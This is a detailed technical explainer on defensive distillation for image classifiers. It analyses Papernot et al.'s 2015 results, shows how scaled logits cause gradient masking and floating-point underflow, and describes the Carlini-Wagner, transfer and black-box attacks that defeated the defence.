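On an undefended digit network, JSMA reached its target class in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts, and the successful attempts changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues also asked online workers to read altered digits. The workers named about 90% of the digits correctly when up to 14.29% of the pixels (112) were changed, against 95% for unaltered digits. When more pixels were changed, they named only 71% correctly. The distillation experiments therefore capped changes at 112 pixels.

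One detail of the attack differs between the two papers. The original JSMA computes its rates from the logits, because rates computed from the softmax probabilities took extreme values and gave worse results. The version that its inventors ran against distilled networks used the probabilities after all, as they told Carlini and Wagner (2016), authors of *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Their test therefore relied on the derivatives that the Jacobian argument is about. (The logit version fails on distilled networks too, for a different reason.)

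### What the experiments found

Papernot and colleagues trained two nine-layer networks, one on MNIST and a wider one on CIFAR-10. Each had four convolutional layers, two pooling layers, two fully connected layers and a softmax. Without distillation, the MNIST network classified 99.51% of the test images correctly and the CIFAR-10 network 80.95%.

For each network they took 100 test pictures and tried to get the network to assign each one to each of the nine other classes, which makes 900 attempts. They stopped an attempt once it had changed 112 features. On MNIST a feature is a pixel. On CIFAR-10 it is one colour value of a pixel, so a picture has 3,072 features and the limit is under 4% of them. They repeated the experiment at nine temperatures. The table gives their percentages as numbers of successful attempts out of 900.

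| Distillation temperature | Successes out of 900, MNIST | Successes out of 900, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 863 | 791 |
| 1 | 819 | 835 |
| 2 | 740 | 789 |
| 5 | 222 | 603 |
| 10 | 61 | 428 |
| 20 | 12 | 164 |
| 30 | 13 | 119 |
| 40 | 4 | 84 |
| 50 | 13 | 56 |
| 100 | 4 | 46 |

At T = 100 the attack's success rate was 0.45% on MNIST, down from 95.89% without distillation, and 5.11% on CIFAR-10, down from 87.89%. From T = 20 upwards the number of successful attacks on MNIST varies only between 4 and 13, so the small fluctuations mean little. The paper has some inconsistencies, such as a CIFAR-10 baseline that appears elsewhere as 89.9%, but they are tiny compared with the effect.

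The T = 1 results deserved more attention because they show that nearly all the protection came from raising the temperature. A student trained at T = 1 still learns from soft labels, but it was barely harder to attack than the undefended network on MNIST and slightly easier on CIFAR-10.

Distillation lowered accuracy by less than 1.28 percentage points on MNIST at every temperature and by at most 1.37 points on CIFAR-10, where some of the distilled networks were more accurate than the original.

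They next checked whether the gradients had shrunk as predicted. For each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, they averaged the size of the gradients that the attack uses. Without distillation, the average exceeded 0.001 for 4,763 pictures and fell below 10⁻⁴⁰ for only 8. With distillation at T = 100, it exceeded 0.001 for 172 pictures and fell below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908. They took this as evidence that distillation had made the network smoother around the test pictures.

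Papernot et al. also estimated robustness, which they defined as the smallest change that causes a misclassification, averaged over typical inputs. On MNIST, the estimate rose from 1.55% of features without distillation to 13.79% at T = 20. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.39% to 2.56% at T = 50.

Finally, they measured average confidence on CIFAR-10, scoring each prediction as the softmax probability of the predicted class if it was right and zero if it was wrong. The average rose from 71.85% at T = 1 to 78.05% at T = 5 and 81.06% at T = 20. On MNIST, confidence was already near 99%, so it had little room to rise.

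Papernot and colleagues had tested one attack and one norm, and they said that other attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, might still work. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) tested that method in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. When it could shift every MNIST pixel by 0.3, it fooled the undefended network on 88.03% of the test pictures and the network distilled at T = 100 on fewer than 1.5%. The defence now seemed to hold against both an attack that changes a few pixels a lot and one that changes every pixel a little.

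### What the derivation leaves out

The Jacobian argument is not quite right even for fixed logits. With two classes, the probability changes with the input at a rate of (1/T) · p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit margin, where p is the confidence at temperature T. As the temperature rises, 1/T falls, but p(1 − p) grows because the confidence moves away from 1. If the logit margin is 10 and its slope is 1, the rate is about 0.000045 at T = 1 and about 0.0025 at T = 100, which is 55 times larger. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive only once T is large compared with the logit margin.

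The more serious problem is that the logits do not stay fixed. A network needs logits T times larger to produce the same probabilities, and so the same loss, at temperature T as at T = 1, so training pushes the logits towards that size. Carlini and Wagner point this out, and *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) also describes logits that grow in proportion to the distillation temperature.

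Replacing z with Tz in the formula above makes each slope T times larger, which cancels the factor 1/T. The probabilities are then those of the ordinary network, and the network at temperature T is exactly as sensitive as an ordinary network at temperature 1. The weights therefore have no reduced sensitivity to store. They instead produce logits that change T times faster with the input.

The consequences are easy to compute for the straight-boundary classifier from the previous section, whose score difference is 3x₁ + 4x₂. The input (0.12, 0.16) has a logit margin of 1. The table lists the L2 length of the gradient of class A's probability at this input and at the nearest boundary point.

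| Network | Gradient at the input | Gradient on the boundary | L2 distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, T = 1 | 0.98 | 1.25 | 0.2 |
| Same logits, temperature raised to 100 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.2 |
| Logits 100 times larger, T = 100 | 0.98 | 1.25 | 0.2 |
| Logits 100 times larger, T = 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 125 | 0.2 |

Papernot and colleagues derived that the gradient at the input would drop from 0.98 to 0.0125 if the temperature rose and nothing else changed. Once the network has adapted to T = 100, the gradient returns to 0.98. When the defender then sets T = 1, the gradient at the input almost disappears, because the softmax output there is so close to 1 that it can barely change. At the boundary, the gradient is 100 times as large as in the ordinary network. The probability is therefore flat near the input and falls sharply at the boundary, which is still 0.2 away.

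The tiny gradients measured on CIFAR-10 were real, but they do not show that the decision boundary had moved farther from the inputs. Each gradient is the slope of the probability at one point, and that slope can be almost zero at any distance from the boundary.

### How much the logits really grew

The rescaling in the table is an idealisation, and trained networks may not follow it. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the MNIST experiment with the same architecture and measured the L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) for each image. The mean was 5.8 without distillation (standard deviation 6.4) and 482 with distillation at T = 100 (standard deviation 457).

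That is an 83-fold increase, close to the hundredfold increase expected from the argument. The L1 norm is a somewhat indirect measure, since adding the same constant to every logit changes the norm without changing any probability or logit margin. But training doesn't reward a large shared constant, so one is unlikely to explain much of the increase.

The evidence on CIFAR-10 is less clear. To explain why the success rate levels off at high temperatures, Papernot and colleagues reported the CIFAR-10 network's average top probability: 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40, where a pure guess among ten classes would give 0.10. A network that had fully adapted to T = 40 would have about the same top probability at that temperature as an ordinary network has at T = 1. The reported values look more like those of a trained network whose temperature someone raised afterwards. Papernot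 and colleagues do not say whether they measured a teacher, a student or an undistilled network, so we can't tell from these figures how far the logits grew.

The growth may fall short in some cases. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* shows that the gradients produced by soft labels shrink roughly as 1/T². A network trained for a fixed 50 epochs (passes through the training set) may therefore stop before its logits have grown enough to match the temperature. The paper also shows that at high temperatures the student is, in effect, trained to copy the teacher's logits, apart from a shared constant. The student's logits therefore take on the scale that the teacher's logits reached through training at T on correct labels.

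This suggests a test that the 2015 experiments lacked, which is to train a network at T = 100 on ordinary correct labels, set its temperature to 1 and attack it without training a student. The attack should succeed if the soft labels provide the protection, but fail almost as badly as it did against the distilled network if the logit scale provides it.

Papernot and colleagues also trained the MNIST network on smoothed labels, with a target of 0.9 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time. They concluded that distillation's robustness came from information about similar classes, which smoothed labels lack. But smoothed labels also limit the logit margin. A network that matches these targets at T = 1 has a margin of ln(0.9/0.01), about 4.5, and any larger margin raises its loss. The result therefore fits the logit-scale explanation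 just as well.

### Robustness as one attack measures it

Separately, the robustness figures may be too high. Papernot and colleagues defined robustness in terms of the smallest change that causes a misclassification, which is the input-space margin with distance counted in features. They could not search exhaustively for that change, so they used the number of features that JSMA altered instead. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the margin, so an average over successful attacks can overstate robustness but cannot understate it.

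At T = 20, the attack on the distilled MNIST network reached its target in 1.34% of attempts, and the robustness estimate was 13.79% of the 784 features, or 108 features. The attack could change at most 112. The paper does not say how failed attempts were counted, but entering most of them as 112 would give an average this close to the cap. A search that gives up at 112 features provides neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of features that must change to reach the target.

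The estimate can be read as a distance only if JSMA finds nearly the smallest change on any network, distilled or not. Papernot and colleagues assumed this, describing existing attacks as approximately optimal whatever the model. They concluded that distillation would not set off an arms race, since it was unclear how an attacker who knew about the defence could use that knowledge.

The assumption was doubtful even for undefended networks. Carlini and Wagner later attacked an ordinary MNIST network with randomly chosen target classes and needed to change 16 pixels on average, while the softmax version of JSMA needed 45. An attack that changes almost three times as many pixels as another on an undefended network is a poor measure of a defended network's robustness. Using their stronger L2 attack, they also found no relation between the distillation temperature and the distance to the nearest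 adversarial example.

The measurements in the 2015 paper also support one another less than they seem to. The gradient sizes, the attack's success rate and the robustness estimate all depend on derivatives of the softmax probabilities at or near the original picture, so making the logits many times larger changes all three, even if the decision boundary doesn't move. The fast gradient sign result from 2016 also depends on these derivatives, because that attack follows the gradient of a loss computed from the same probabilities.

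### Confidence as a sign of quality

Papernot and colleagues counted the rise in confidence as a further benefit. Because distillation raises confidence over much of the input space, they expected it to produce "strictly better models".

The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with a change in the scale of the logits. At T = 20 the network classified 81.39% of the test pictures correctly, and its average confidence, with errors counted as zero, was 81.06%. Its average confidence on the pictures it got right was therefore about 99.6%. At T = 1 the same calculation gives between 87% and 90%. Accuracy barely changed, so the network was giving roughly the same answers with much higher confidence. Scaling up the logits of an unchanged network would also do that.

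Two of the inventors, Papernot and McDaniel, revised their account in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017). They accepted that attackers could evade the original defence and attributed one of its failures to gradient masking. They proposed a variant that keeps both networks at temperature 1 throughout, which they said addressed the "numerical instabilities" of the first version. *Improving Defensive Distillation using Teacher Assistant* (2023) nevertheless repeats the 2015 reasoning. Its evidence that a higher temperature smooths the network is the share of test images with an average gradient close to zero, this time below 10⁻¹⁰, and it infers that an attacker would need a larger perturbation.

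## How large logits make gradients vanish

As the logit margin on an input grows, the cross-entropy loss becomes less sensitive to the pixels, and the gradient that an attacker wants to follow shrinks exponentially towards zero. Distillation at T = 100 increases the logits enough to push this gradient below the smallest number that ordinary software can store, regardless of where the decision boundary lies.

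### The gradient of the loss

Suppose there are two classes and the network classifies the input x correctly with logit margin m. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The pixels affect the loss only through m, so the gradient with respect to the input is the slope of the loss in m multiplied by the gradient of m. That slope is −1 / (1 + eᵐ), which equals −(1 − p), where p is the confidence. Therefore

∇loss(x) = −(1 − p) ∇m(x).

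An attacker raises the loss by moving in the direction −∇m(x), which also lowers the margin fastest. The factor 1 − p is a positive number, so it changes the length of the loss gradient but not its direction.

For m = 5 the factor is 1 / (1 + e⁵), or about 0.0067. Multiplying the logits by 100 raises the margin to 500 and lowers the factor to about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸. The gradient of the loss becomes about 10²¹³ times shorter, even though the gradient of the margin becomes 100 times longer.

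With more classes, let gⱼ be the lead of the correct class over class j, as before. The loss is the logarithm of 1 plus the sum of e^(−gⱼ) over all the wrong classes, and its gradient is

∇loss(x) = −[the sum of pⱼ ∇gⱼ(x) over all wrong classes j],

where pⱼ is the probability of class j. The weights pⱼ add up to 1 − p, so the gradient shrinks for the same reason as with two classes. Rescaling also changes the weights relative to one another. For the cat picture with logits 8, 3 and 1, dog has e², or about 7, times the weight of fox. After a tenfold rescaling it has e²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸, times the weight, and the gradient describes almost nothing but the cat's lead over the runner-up.

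### What 32-bit arithmetic does to the factor

Most neural-network software stores numbers in 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven significant digits over a limited range. Papernot and colleagues used this precision so that graphics processors could speed up the calculations. The smallest positive number the format can represent is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

In 32-bit floating point, the confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the margin m passes about 17, because neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. The probability of the other class is close to e⁻ᵐ and does not round to zero until m reaches about 104, because 32-bit numbers are much closer together near zero.

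| Logit margin | Exact value of 1 − p | Stored confidence | Stored probability of the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 500 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 1 | 0 |

At margins between 17 and 104, the gradient is nonzero but can be wrong. It is usually calculated from the slope of the loss with respect to each logit, which is p − 1 for the correct class and pⱼ for each wrong class j. At a margin of 20, the stored value of p − 1 is zero, while pⱼ is still correct. The resulting input gradient keeps the part an attacker needs to raise the rival's logit but loses the part needed to lower the correct one. Above 104, both parts are zero.

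Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, put the margin at which the gradient becomes zero at 16.64 for 16-bit numbers, 103.28 for 32-bit and 744.44 for 64-bit. At these margins, e⁻ᵐ equals the smallest positive number each format can hold. The 32-bit limit is slightly higher in practice, at 104, because values more than half that size round up to it instead of down to zero. On hardware that replaces the very smallest numbers with zero, the 32-bit limit falls to about 87.

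The problem still occurs in practice. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a paper on adversarial attacks and voting, reports gradients of exactly zero during projected gradient descent, an iterative attack that takes small steps and returns the image to the permitted range whenever it leaves. The zeros appeared at the final softmax layer, and an experiment traced them to 32-bit arithmetic.

### What the factor of 10³⁰ measured

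On CIFAR-10, distillation at T = 100 left 7,908 of 10,000 test images with gradient magnitudes below 10⁻⁴⁰. Papernot and colleagues described this collapse as a reduction in the network's sensitivity by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

The softmax can produce a factor of this size without any change to the boundary if it saturates, meaning that its output is so close to 0 or 1 that it barely changes. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the margin. If an ordinary network is 68% confident on a picture, the margin is 0.75 and p(1 − p) is about 0.22. Multiplying the logits by 100 raises the margin to 75 and reduces p(1 − p) to about 2.7 × 10⁻³³. The margin's gradient also grows a hundredfold, so the gradient of the probability becomes about 8 × 10²⁹ times smaller. The factor is larger for pictures with larger margins.

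The amplitudes also indicate how far the logits grew on CIFAR-10, which the average top probabilities left open. A probability gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ requires a margin above about 92 if the entries in the margin's gradient are around 1, and above about 97 if they are around 100. So roughly four in five test pictures probably had margins of at least this size at T = 1. Ordinary margins could explain such small gradients only if the logits themselves had almost no slope. That is hard to believe of a network that still classified about 80% of the pictures correctly, since its logits had to differ from one picture to the next.

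In the straight-boundary example with the logits multiplied by 100, the attacker starts 0.2 from the boundary with a margin of 100. The probability stays above 0.99 until the margin has dropped to 4.6, when the attacker is only 0.009 from the boundary. Nearly all of the fall in probability therefore takes place in the last 5% of the path.

Gradients also vanish in ordinary networks, but less severely. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial version for 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target class's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, so its probability followed an S-shaped curve. They reported that the average gradient of one probability-based attack objective was 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, around the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. Larger logits make this curve steeper and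 leave more of the path flat.

Papernot and colleagues were right that the distilled network's probabilities barely change around each picture, but its input-space margins could not have grown by a factor of 10³⁰. The 3,072 values in each of their CIFAR-10 test pictures lay between −2.22 and 2.62, so no two pictures within that range can be more than about 268 apart in the L2 norm. Their estimate of robustness on CIFAR-10 rose less than sevenfold.

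### Attacks that use the softmax output

Carlini and Wagner examined why each existing attack failed on distilled networks. Several failed because they took derivatives of the softmax output.

The L-BFGS attack, named after its optimisation algorithm, searches for a valid image x′ that minimises c‖x − x′‖² plus a loss, usually the cross-entropy for the target label. It repeats the search for many values of the constant c to find the closest adversarial example. If the gradient of the loss rounds to zero, only the distance term is left. The gradient of that term is also zero at the starting point x′ = x, so the search stops there. Carlini and Wagner give this as the reason the attack fails, and note that dividing the logits by T before the softmax fixes the problem.

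For a target class t other than the predicted class, the loss is −ln pₜ, and its gradient is the sum of pⱼ ∇(zⱼ − zₜ) over all the other classes j. The predicted class is in this sum with a weight of almost 1, so in exact arithmetic the gradient does not vanish, and enlarging the logits a hundredfold makes it about 100 times longer. The calculation fails only if the software computes pₜ first and then takes its logarithm. Once pₜ has rounded to zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the chain rule multiplies infinity by zero. Some software prevents this by holding pₜ above a small floor, but then the gradient is exactly zero, because the floor does not depend on the pixels. Computing the loss directly from the logits avoids both problems.

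Targeted and untargeted attacks can therefore behave differently on the same saturated network. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu and Xu (2025) analyse the errors separately for targeted and untargeted attacks, and within each kind for attempts that have and have not yet succeeded.

Carlini and Wagner also blame zero gradients for the failure of DeepFool, the attack built on the first-order estimate. This explanation makes sense if the attack works on probabilities. In the straight-boundary example, the probability of class A exceeds that of class B by 0.46 at the input, and the gradient of this lead has length 1.97. DeepFool's first estimate of the distance is therefore 0.235, close to the true 0.2. When the logits are multiplied by 100, the lead is 1 and its gradient has length 4 × 10⁻⁴¹, so the estimate is about 3 × 10⁴⁰.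 Scale does not affect DeepFool when it runs on the logits, so the failure comes from using probabilities rather than from the method itself.

Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA on the softmax output. Probabilities add up to 1, so if a pair of pixels raises the target's probability at a rate α, it changes the sum of all the others at a rate β = −α, and the score −αβ is α². When the predicted class's probability is close to 1, α is approximately pₜ times the rate at which the pair raises the target's logit relative to the predicted class's. The factor pₜ is the same for every pair, so in exact arithmetic it does not affect which pair JSMA selects.

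The attack thus depends on pₜ only because computers round. When α rounds to zero, no pair meets the condition α > 0. The score fails even earlier, because squaring a small number doubles its negative exponent. If the logit slopes are around 1, α² rounds to zero when the predicted class leads the target by about 52, half the lead at which pₜ rounds to zero. At T = 100, that corresponds to a lead of about 0.5 in an ordinary network.

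### JSMA on the logits

The logit version of JSMA has no softmax to saturate, and Carlini and Wagner attribute its failure to how the attack weights the classes. The sum β gives equal weight to every class other than the target, although a class whose logit is far below the largest has no effect on the label.

In one of their examples, JSMA rejects a pixel change that would raise the target's logit by 10 because it would also raise the least likely class's logit by 15. Suppose the logits were 10 for the predicted class, 0 for the target and −100 for the least likely class. The change would bring the target level with the predicted class, while the least likely class would rise only to −85 and still have a probability of practically zero.

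Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation magnifies this weakness by making the logits T times larger, but that can't be the whole explanation. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies α and β by 100. Their signs stay the same and every pair's score is multiplied by 10,000, so the attack chooses the same pixels in the same order. If a distilled network were only a rescaled copy of an ordinary one, JSMA on the logits would work equally well on both.

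Distillation must therefore also change how the logits respond to pixels relative to one another. Training on soft labels at a high temperature may force the student to match the teacher's scores for even the least likely classes, which would make those logits vary more than they do in an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner mention that slight variation in very unlikely classes can stop the attack, but they don't measure how much of this variation distillation adds.

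### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a component of 10⁻³⁰ has the same effect as a component of 1. With two classes and exact arithmetic, multiplying the logits by a positive constant never changes the attack. The attack fails when the gradient rounds to zero, because the sign of zero is zero and the method returns the original image. An evaluator who counts these unchanged images as failed attacks is reporting the network's ordinary accuracy as its robustness.

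With three or more classes, rescaling can change the gradient's direction even before any rounding. Suppose that brightening one pixel of the cat picture raises the cat's lead over dog at a rate of 1 and lowers its lead over fox at a rate of 10. At the original scale, dog has 7.4 times the weight of fox, so the weighted effects on the cat's lead are 7.4 and −10, and brightening the pixel raises the loss. After a tenfold rescaling, dog has 5 × 10⁸ times the weight of fox, and the attack darkens the pixel instead. Each direction is right for a different mixture of rival classes.

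Rounding alone may not explain why this attack fails on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner found that it still fails after they divide the logits by T, and they could not explain why.

Yu and Xu isolated the effect of scale with an iterative version of the attack. Their CIFAR-10 network classifies 84.92% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and about 55% under an ordinary attack with the cross-entropy loss. Before each of 100 steps, they rescaled the logits so that the margin between the top two equalled a chosen value. Once this value passed the threshold for the number format, the calculated gradient was zero, the attack left the pictures unchanged, and the measured robust accuracy equalled the accuracy on unaltered pictures. Rescaling did not change the network's decisions, so the gap between 55% and 85% came entirely from the scale of the logits used in the attack.

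When the margin was below the threshold, smaller rounding errors still affected the attack. These errors were smallest at a margin of about 1 and grew again as the margin approached zero, which happens as an attacked image nears the decision boundary.

More precise arithmetic raises the margin at which the gradient becomes zero. A margin of 500 gives a zero gradient in 32-bit arithmetic but not in 64-bit, and a margin of 800 gives zero in both. Yu and Xu repeated their test in 16, 32 and 64 bits and found the same pattern each time, except that the point of failure shifted. They advise against higher precision as a remedy because it slows the calculation considerably. They also caution that floating-point error explains only part of the overestimated robustness in published defences. They plotted the margins for three defences, and in two of them the margins stayed below 10, too small for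 underflow in 32 bits.

### Gradient masking

Researchers call this effect on gradient-based attacks gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, credit the term to a 2017 paper by Papernot and others, which applies it to a defence that "does not have useful gradients" for generating adversarial examples. Papernot was also first author of the paper that proposed defensive distillation, whose best-known flaw is gradient masking.

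*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) gives a more geometric definition, in which a defence masks its gradients if the local gradient does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Its example is a saturated softmax that leads to zero loss and zero gradients, but the definition also covers gradients of normal size that point the wrong way. By this definition, much of the masking in a distilled network comes from rounding, since with two classes rescaling the logits does not change the direction of the exact gradient, and only the rounded gradient is useless.

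Athalye and colleagues introduced a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for defences whose design necessarily masks gradients. They distinguish these from defences whose gradients point the wrong way only as a result of training. They found obfuscated gradients in seven of the nine defences they examined from a leading 2018 conference. Some of those defences used operations with no usable derivative or added randomness at test time. Others ran a network many times in succession, so the gradient shrank or exploded as it passed back through the long calculation. They use "vanishing gradients" only for such long calculations. They classify numerical instability, which zeroes the gradients of a distilled network, under "shattered" gradients, meaning gradients that are missing or incorrect.

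Athalye and colleagues also list signs that should make an evaluator suspect masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one with access.
- Random sampling near an input finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed.
- A larger permitted change doesn't raise the attack's success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some inputs.

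They warn that the signs may not catch every case. The last sign is the easiest to justify, because an attacker who may change a picture without limit can replace it with a picture of something else. A gradient attack that starts where the gradient is exactly zero never moves, so it fails this test at any limit. The 2015 experiments on defensive distillation could not have revealed the problem this way, because they stopped every attack at 112 changed features.

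## The attacks that broke defensive distillation

Distillation at a high temperature makes the softmax gradients useless, but an attacker does not have to follow those gradients. A scale-invariant attack gives the same result when all the logits are multiplied by the same positive factor. In 2016 and 2017, researchers fooled distilled networks with such attacks and with an older attack corrected for the scale of the logits.

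### Dividing the logits by T

An attacker who has the network's weights can compute any function of its logits, and need not use the softmax at T = 1 that the defender deploys. In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner attacked a distilled MNIST network through a softmax of their own:

F̂(x) = softmax(z(x) / T),

where z(x) is the list of logits and T is the distillation temperature. This softmax gives every picture the same label as the deployed network, and only the gradients change. Dividing by 100 brings the average L1 norm of the distilled network's logits down from 482 to 4.8, close to the ordinary network's 5.8.

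Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the distillation temperature before the softmax and used the result in JSMA, the attack that had seemed to show the defence worked. JSMA chooses pixels by how fast each class's output changes with them. Computing these rates from probabilities instead of logits keeps very unlikely classes from ruling out a useful pixel, and the division keeps the gradients of those probabilities from rounding to zero. They also replaced the score −αβ, where α is the target class's rate and β is the sum of the other classes' rates, with α − β, which worked slightly better. Searching single pixels instead of pairs worked just as well.

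For probabilities, β equals −α, so α − β is 2α and the attack picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest. The best pair is always the two best single pixels, so the search over pairs was unnecessary. Dropping it cut the attack's computation by a factor of several hundred.

At T = 100, the modified attack reached its target class in 96.4% of attempts and changed 36.4 of the 784 pixels on average. The original JSMA had succeeded in under 0.5%. The modified attack also worked at the other temperatures Carlini and Wagner tested between 1 and 100. On an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner said this comparison was not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. The figures therefore do not show that distillation weakened the network, but they show none of the protection reported in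 2015.

Not knowing T should make little difference to an attacker. The attacker can see the scale of the logits directly, and dividing them by any number that brings the typical logit margin down to around 1 will keep the gradients within the range of 32-bit numbers.

### The Carlini-Wagner objective

The attack in Carlini and Wagner's longer paper needs no temperature at all. Its goal is the smallest change δ that makes the network output a chosen wrong class t, with every pixel still between 0 and 1. The requirement "the label is t" is awkward for an optimiser, because it is either true or false and has no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a number that reaches zero exactly when t catches up with the leading class:

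f(x′) = max( [the largest logit among the classes other than t] − z_t(x′), 0 ).

The L2 version of the attack then minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ),

where c is a positive constant. If c is too small, the cheapest solution barely alters the picture and the label survives. If c is too large, the search rushes towards the target class with little regard for distance. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the adversarial examples lay further away. The best choice was usually the smallest c that worked. Carlini and Wagner looked for it separately for each picture with 20 rounds of binary search, running up to 10,000 optimisation steps in each round.

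Because the attack searches over c, rescaling the logits doesn't stop it. When every logit grows by a factor a, the difference inside f also grows by a and the clipping point stays at zero, so f becomes a·f. A constant of c/a on the rescaled network then gives the same objective as c on the original, and every optimisation step is the same. The binary search ends at a smaller constant and returns the same image.

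The straight-boundary classifier with score difference 3x₁ + 4x₂ illustrates this. An attacker who starts at (0.12, 0.16) and moves a distance s straight towards the boundary has the objective s² + c · max(1 − 5s, 0). The minimum is at s = 2.5c until c reaches 0.08, where s is 0.2 and the attacker is on the boundary. With the logits multiplied by 100, the objective is s² + c · max(100 − 500s, 0). Its minimum is at s = 250c until the attacker reaches the boundary, which is still at s = 0.2 but now requires a c of only 0.0008, a hundredth of the earlier value.

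Carlini and Wagner also used the same f in an L-infinity attack and an L0 attack. The L-infinity attack penalises only the part of each pixel's change that exceeds a threshold, and it lowers the threshold by a tenth each time all the changes fit under it. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixel whose change contributes least to the result, and repeats until the L2 attack fails on the remaining pixels. Both start with a very small c and double it until they succeed, so if the logits are a hundred times larger, they just need about seven fewer doublings.

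### Why cross-entropy did worse

Carlini and Wagner tried seven candidates for f on 1,000 random MNIST attacks. The clipped difference between logits reached every randomly chosen target class. The same difference taken between softmax probabilities reached only 44% of them, although nobody had distilled the network. Cross-entropy, which earlier papers had usually recommended, reached every target with an average distortion of 4.35, against 3.47 for the logit difference. (Carlini and Wagner call these figures L2 distances, but they are larger than the distances reported elsewhere in the paper for the same attack, so they are useful only for comparing candidates.)

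Their explanation is that a single constant c can work for a whole search only if the distance term and the label term stay in proportion throughout. Because the target's probability is almost flat near the original picture, an objective built on it needs a c of around a million before the search moves at all. Once the search has left the flat region, that c is far too big, and the attack no longer keeps the distance small. For one of the probability-based objectives, the best constant averaged 10⁶. The logit difference avoids this problem because its gradient stays roughly the same size all along the path.

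The explanation fits cross-entropy less well than it fits the probabilities, because the logarithm in the targeted loss cancels most of the flattening, at least in exact arithmetic. Another of the seven candidates appears to be cross-entropy plus a constant (the printed formula contains a misprint), and its average distortion was 3.58, only 3% above the best. Some of cross-entropy's poor result may therefore come from how the software calculated it. Carlini and Wagner describe cross-entropy as the worst of the seven, although it reached every random target and the probability differences missed more than half.

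### Success in every norm, at every temperature

On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks distilled at T = 100, the earlier attacks found no adversarial examples, while the three Carlini-Wagner attacks reached the chosen class every time. Carlini and Wagner counted a success however large the change to the input was, so the 100% rate shows only that the search does not stall on a distilled network. The evidence about robustness is the distance between the original and adversarial inputs.

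In their clearest experiment, Carlini and Wagner distilled MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked them with both JSMA and their own L2 attack. JSMA's success rate dropped rapidly as the temperature rose, as it had in 2015. But the mean L2 distance to the adversarial examples that their own attack found was practically uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). If high temperatures had moved the decision boundary away from the images, this distance would have risen with temperature.

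### Transfer from an undefended network

An adversarial example built for one network often fools another that does the same task, even if the two were trained on different images. An attacker can therefore build examples on an ordinary network and use them against the distilled one. This attack doesn't use the distilled network's logits, so their scale has no effect on it.

Examples that only just cross the first network's boundary transfer badly, because the second network's boundary is in a slightly different place. Carlini and Wagner fixed this by moving the clipping point in f from 0 to −κ, where κ is positive. The optimiser then keeps changing the input until the target class's logit exceeds every other class's logit by κ. They call the results high-confidence adversarial examples.

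They first measured transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training pictures. The success rate rose steadily as κ increased from 0 and levelled off near 100% at κ = 20. When the second network was distilled, the success rate did not reach 100% until κ = 40.

Like any other logit margin, κ depends on the scale of the network on which the attacker builds the examples. In the straight-boundary example, a lead of 1 for the wrong class puts the example 0.2 beyond the boundary. After a hundredfold rescaling, the same lead puts it only 0.002 beyond. Comparing 40 with 20 is legitimate because the attacker built the examples on an ordinary network both times. The difference suggests that the distilled network's boundary lies somewhat further out than a second ordinary network's, or runs in a somewhat different direction. Carlini and Wagner do not report how large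 the changes were at κ = 40, so the extra lead cannot be converted into a distance.

An attack can also work without the training data. Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) assumed an attacker who can submit pictures and see only the labels the model returns. Their paper, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, introduced the term "gradient masking".

1. Collect a small set of pictures (150 in one MNIST experiment) and ask the target network to label them.
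2. Train a substitute network on those labels.
3. Make a new picture from each old one by shifting every pixel slightly in the direction to which the substitute's output for that label is most sensitive. Ask the target to label the new pictures as well.
4. Train the substitute again on the larger set, and repeat. Each round doubles the set.
5. Attack the substitute with an ordinary gradient method and send the results to the target.

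They tried this on MNIST networks distilled at T = 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when they ran it directly on the distilled networks, but the pictures it produced from the substitute fooled those networks at all three temperatures. They suggested that distillation shrinks the gradients near the training pictures, while the undistilled substitute still has the gradients that the attack needs.

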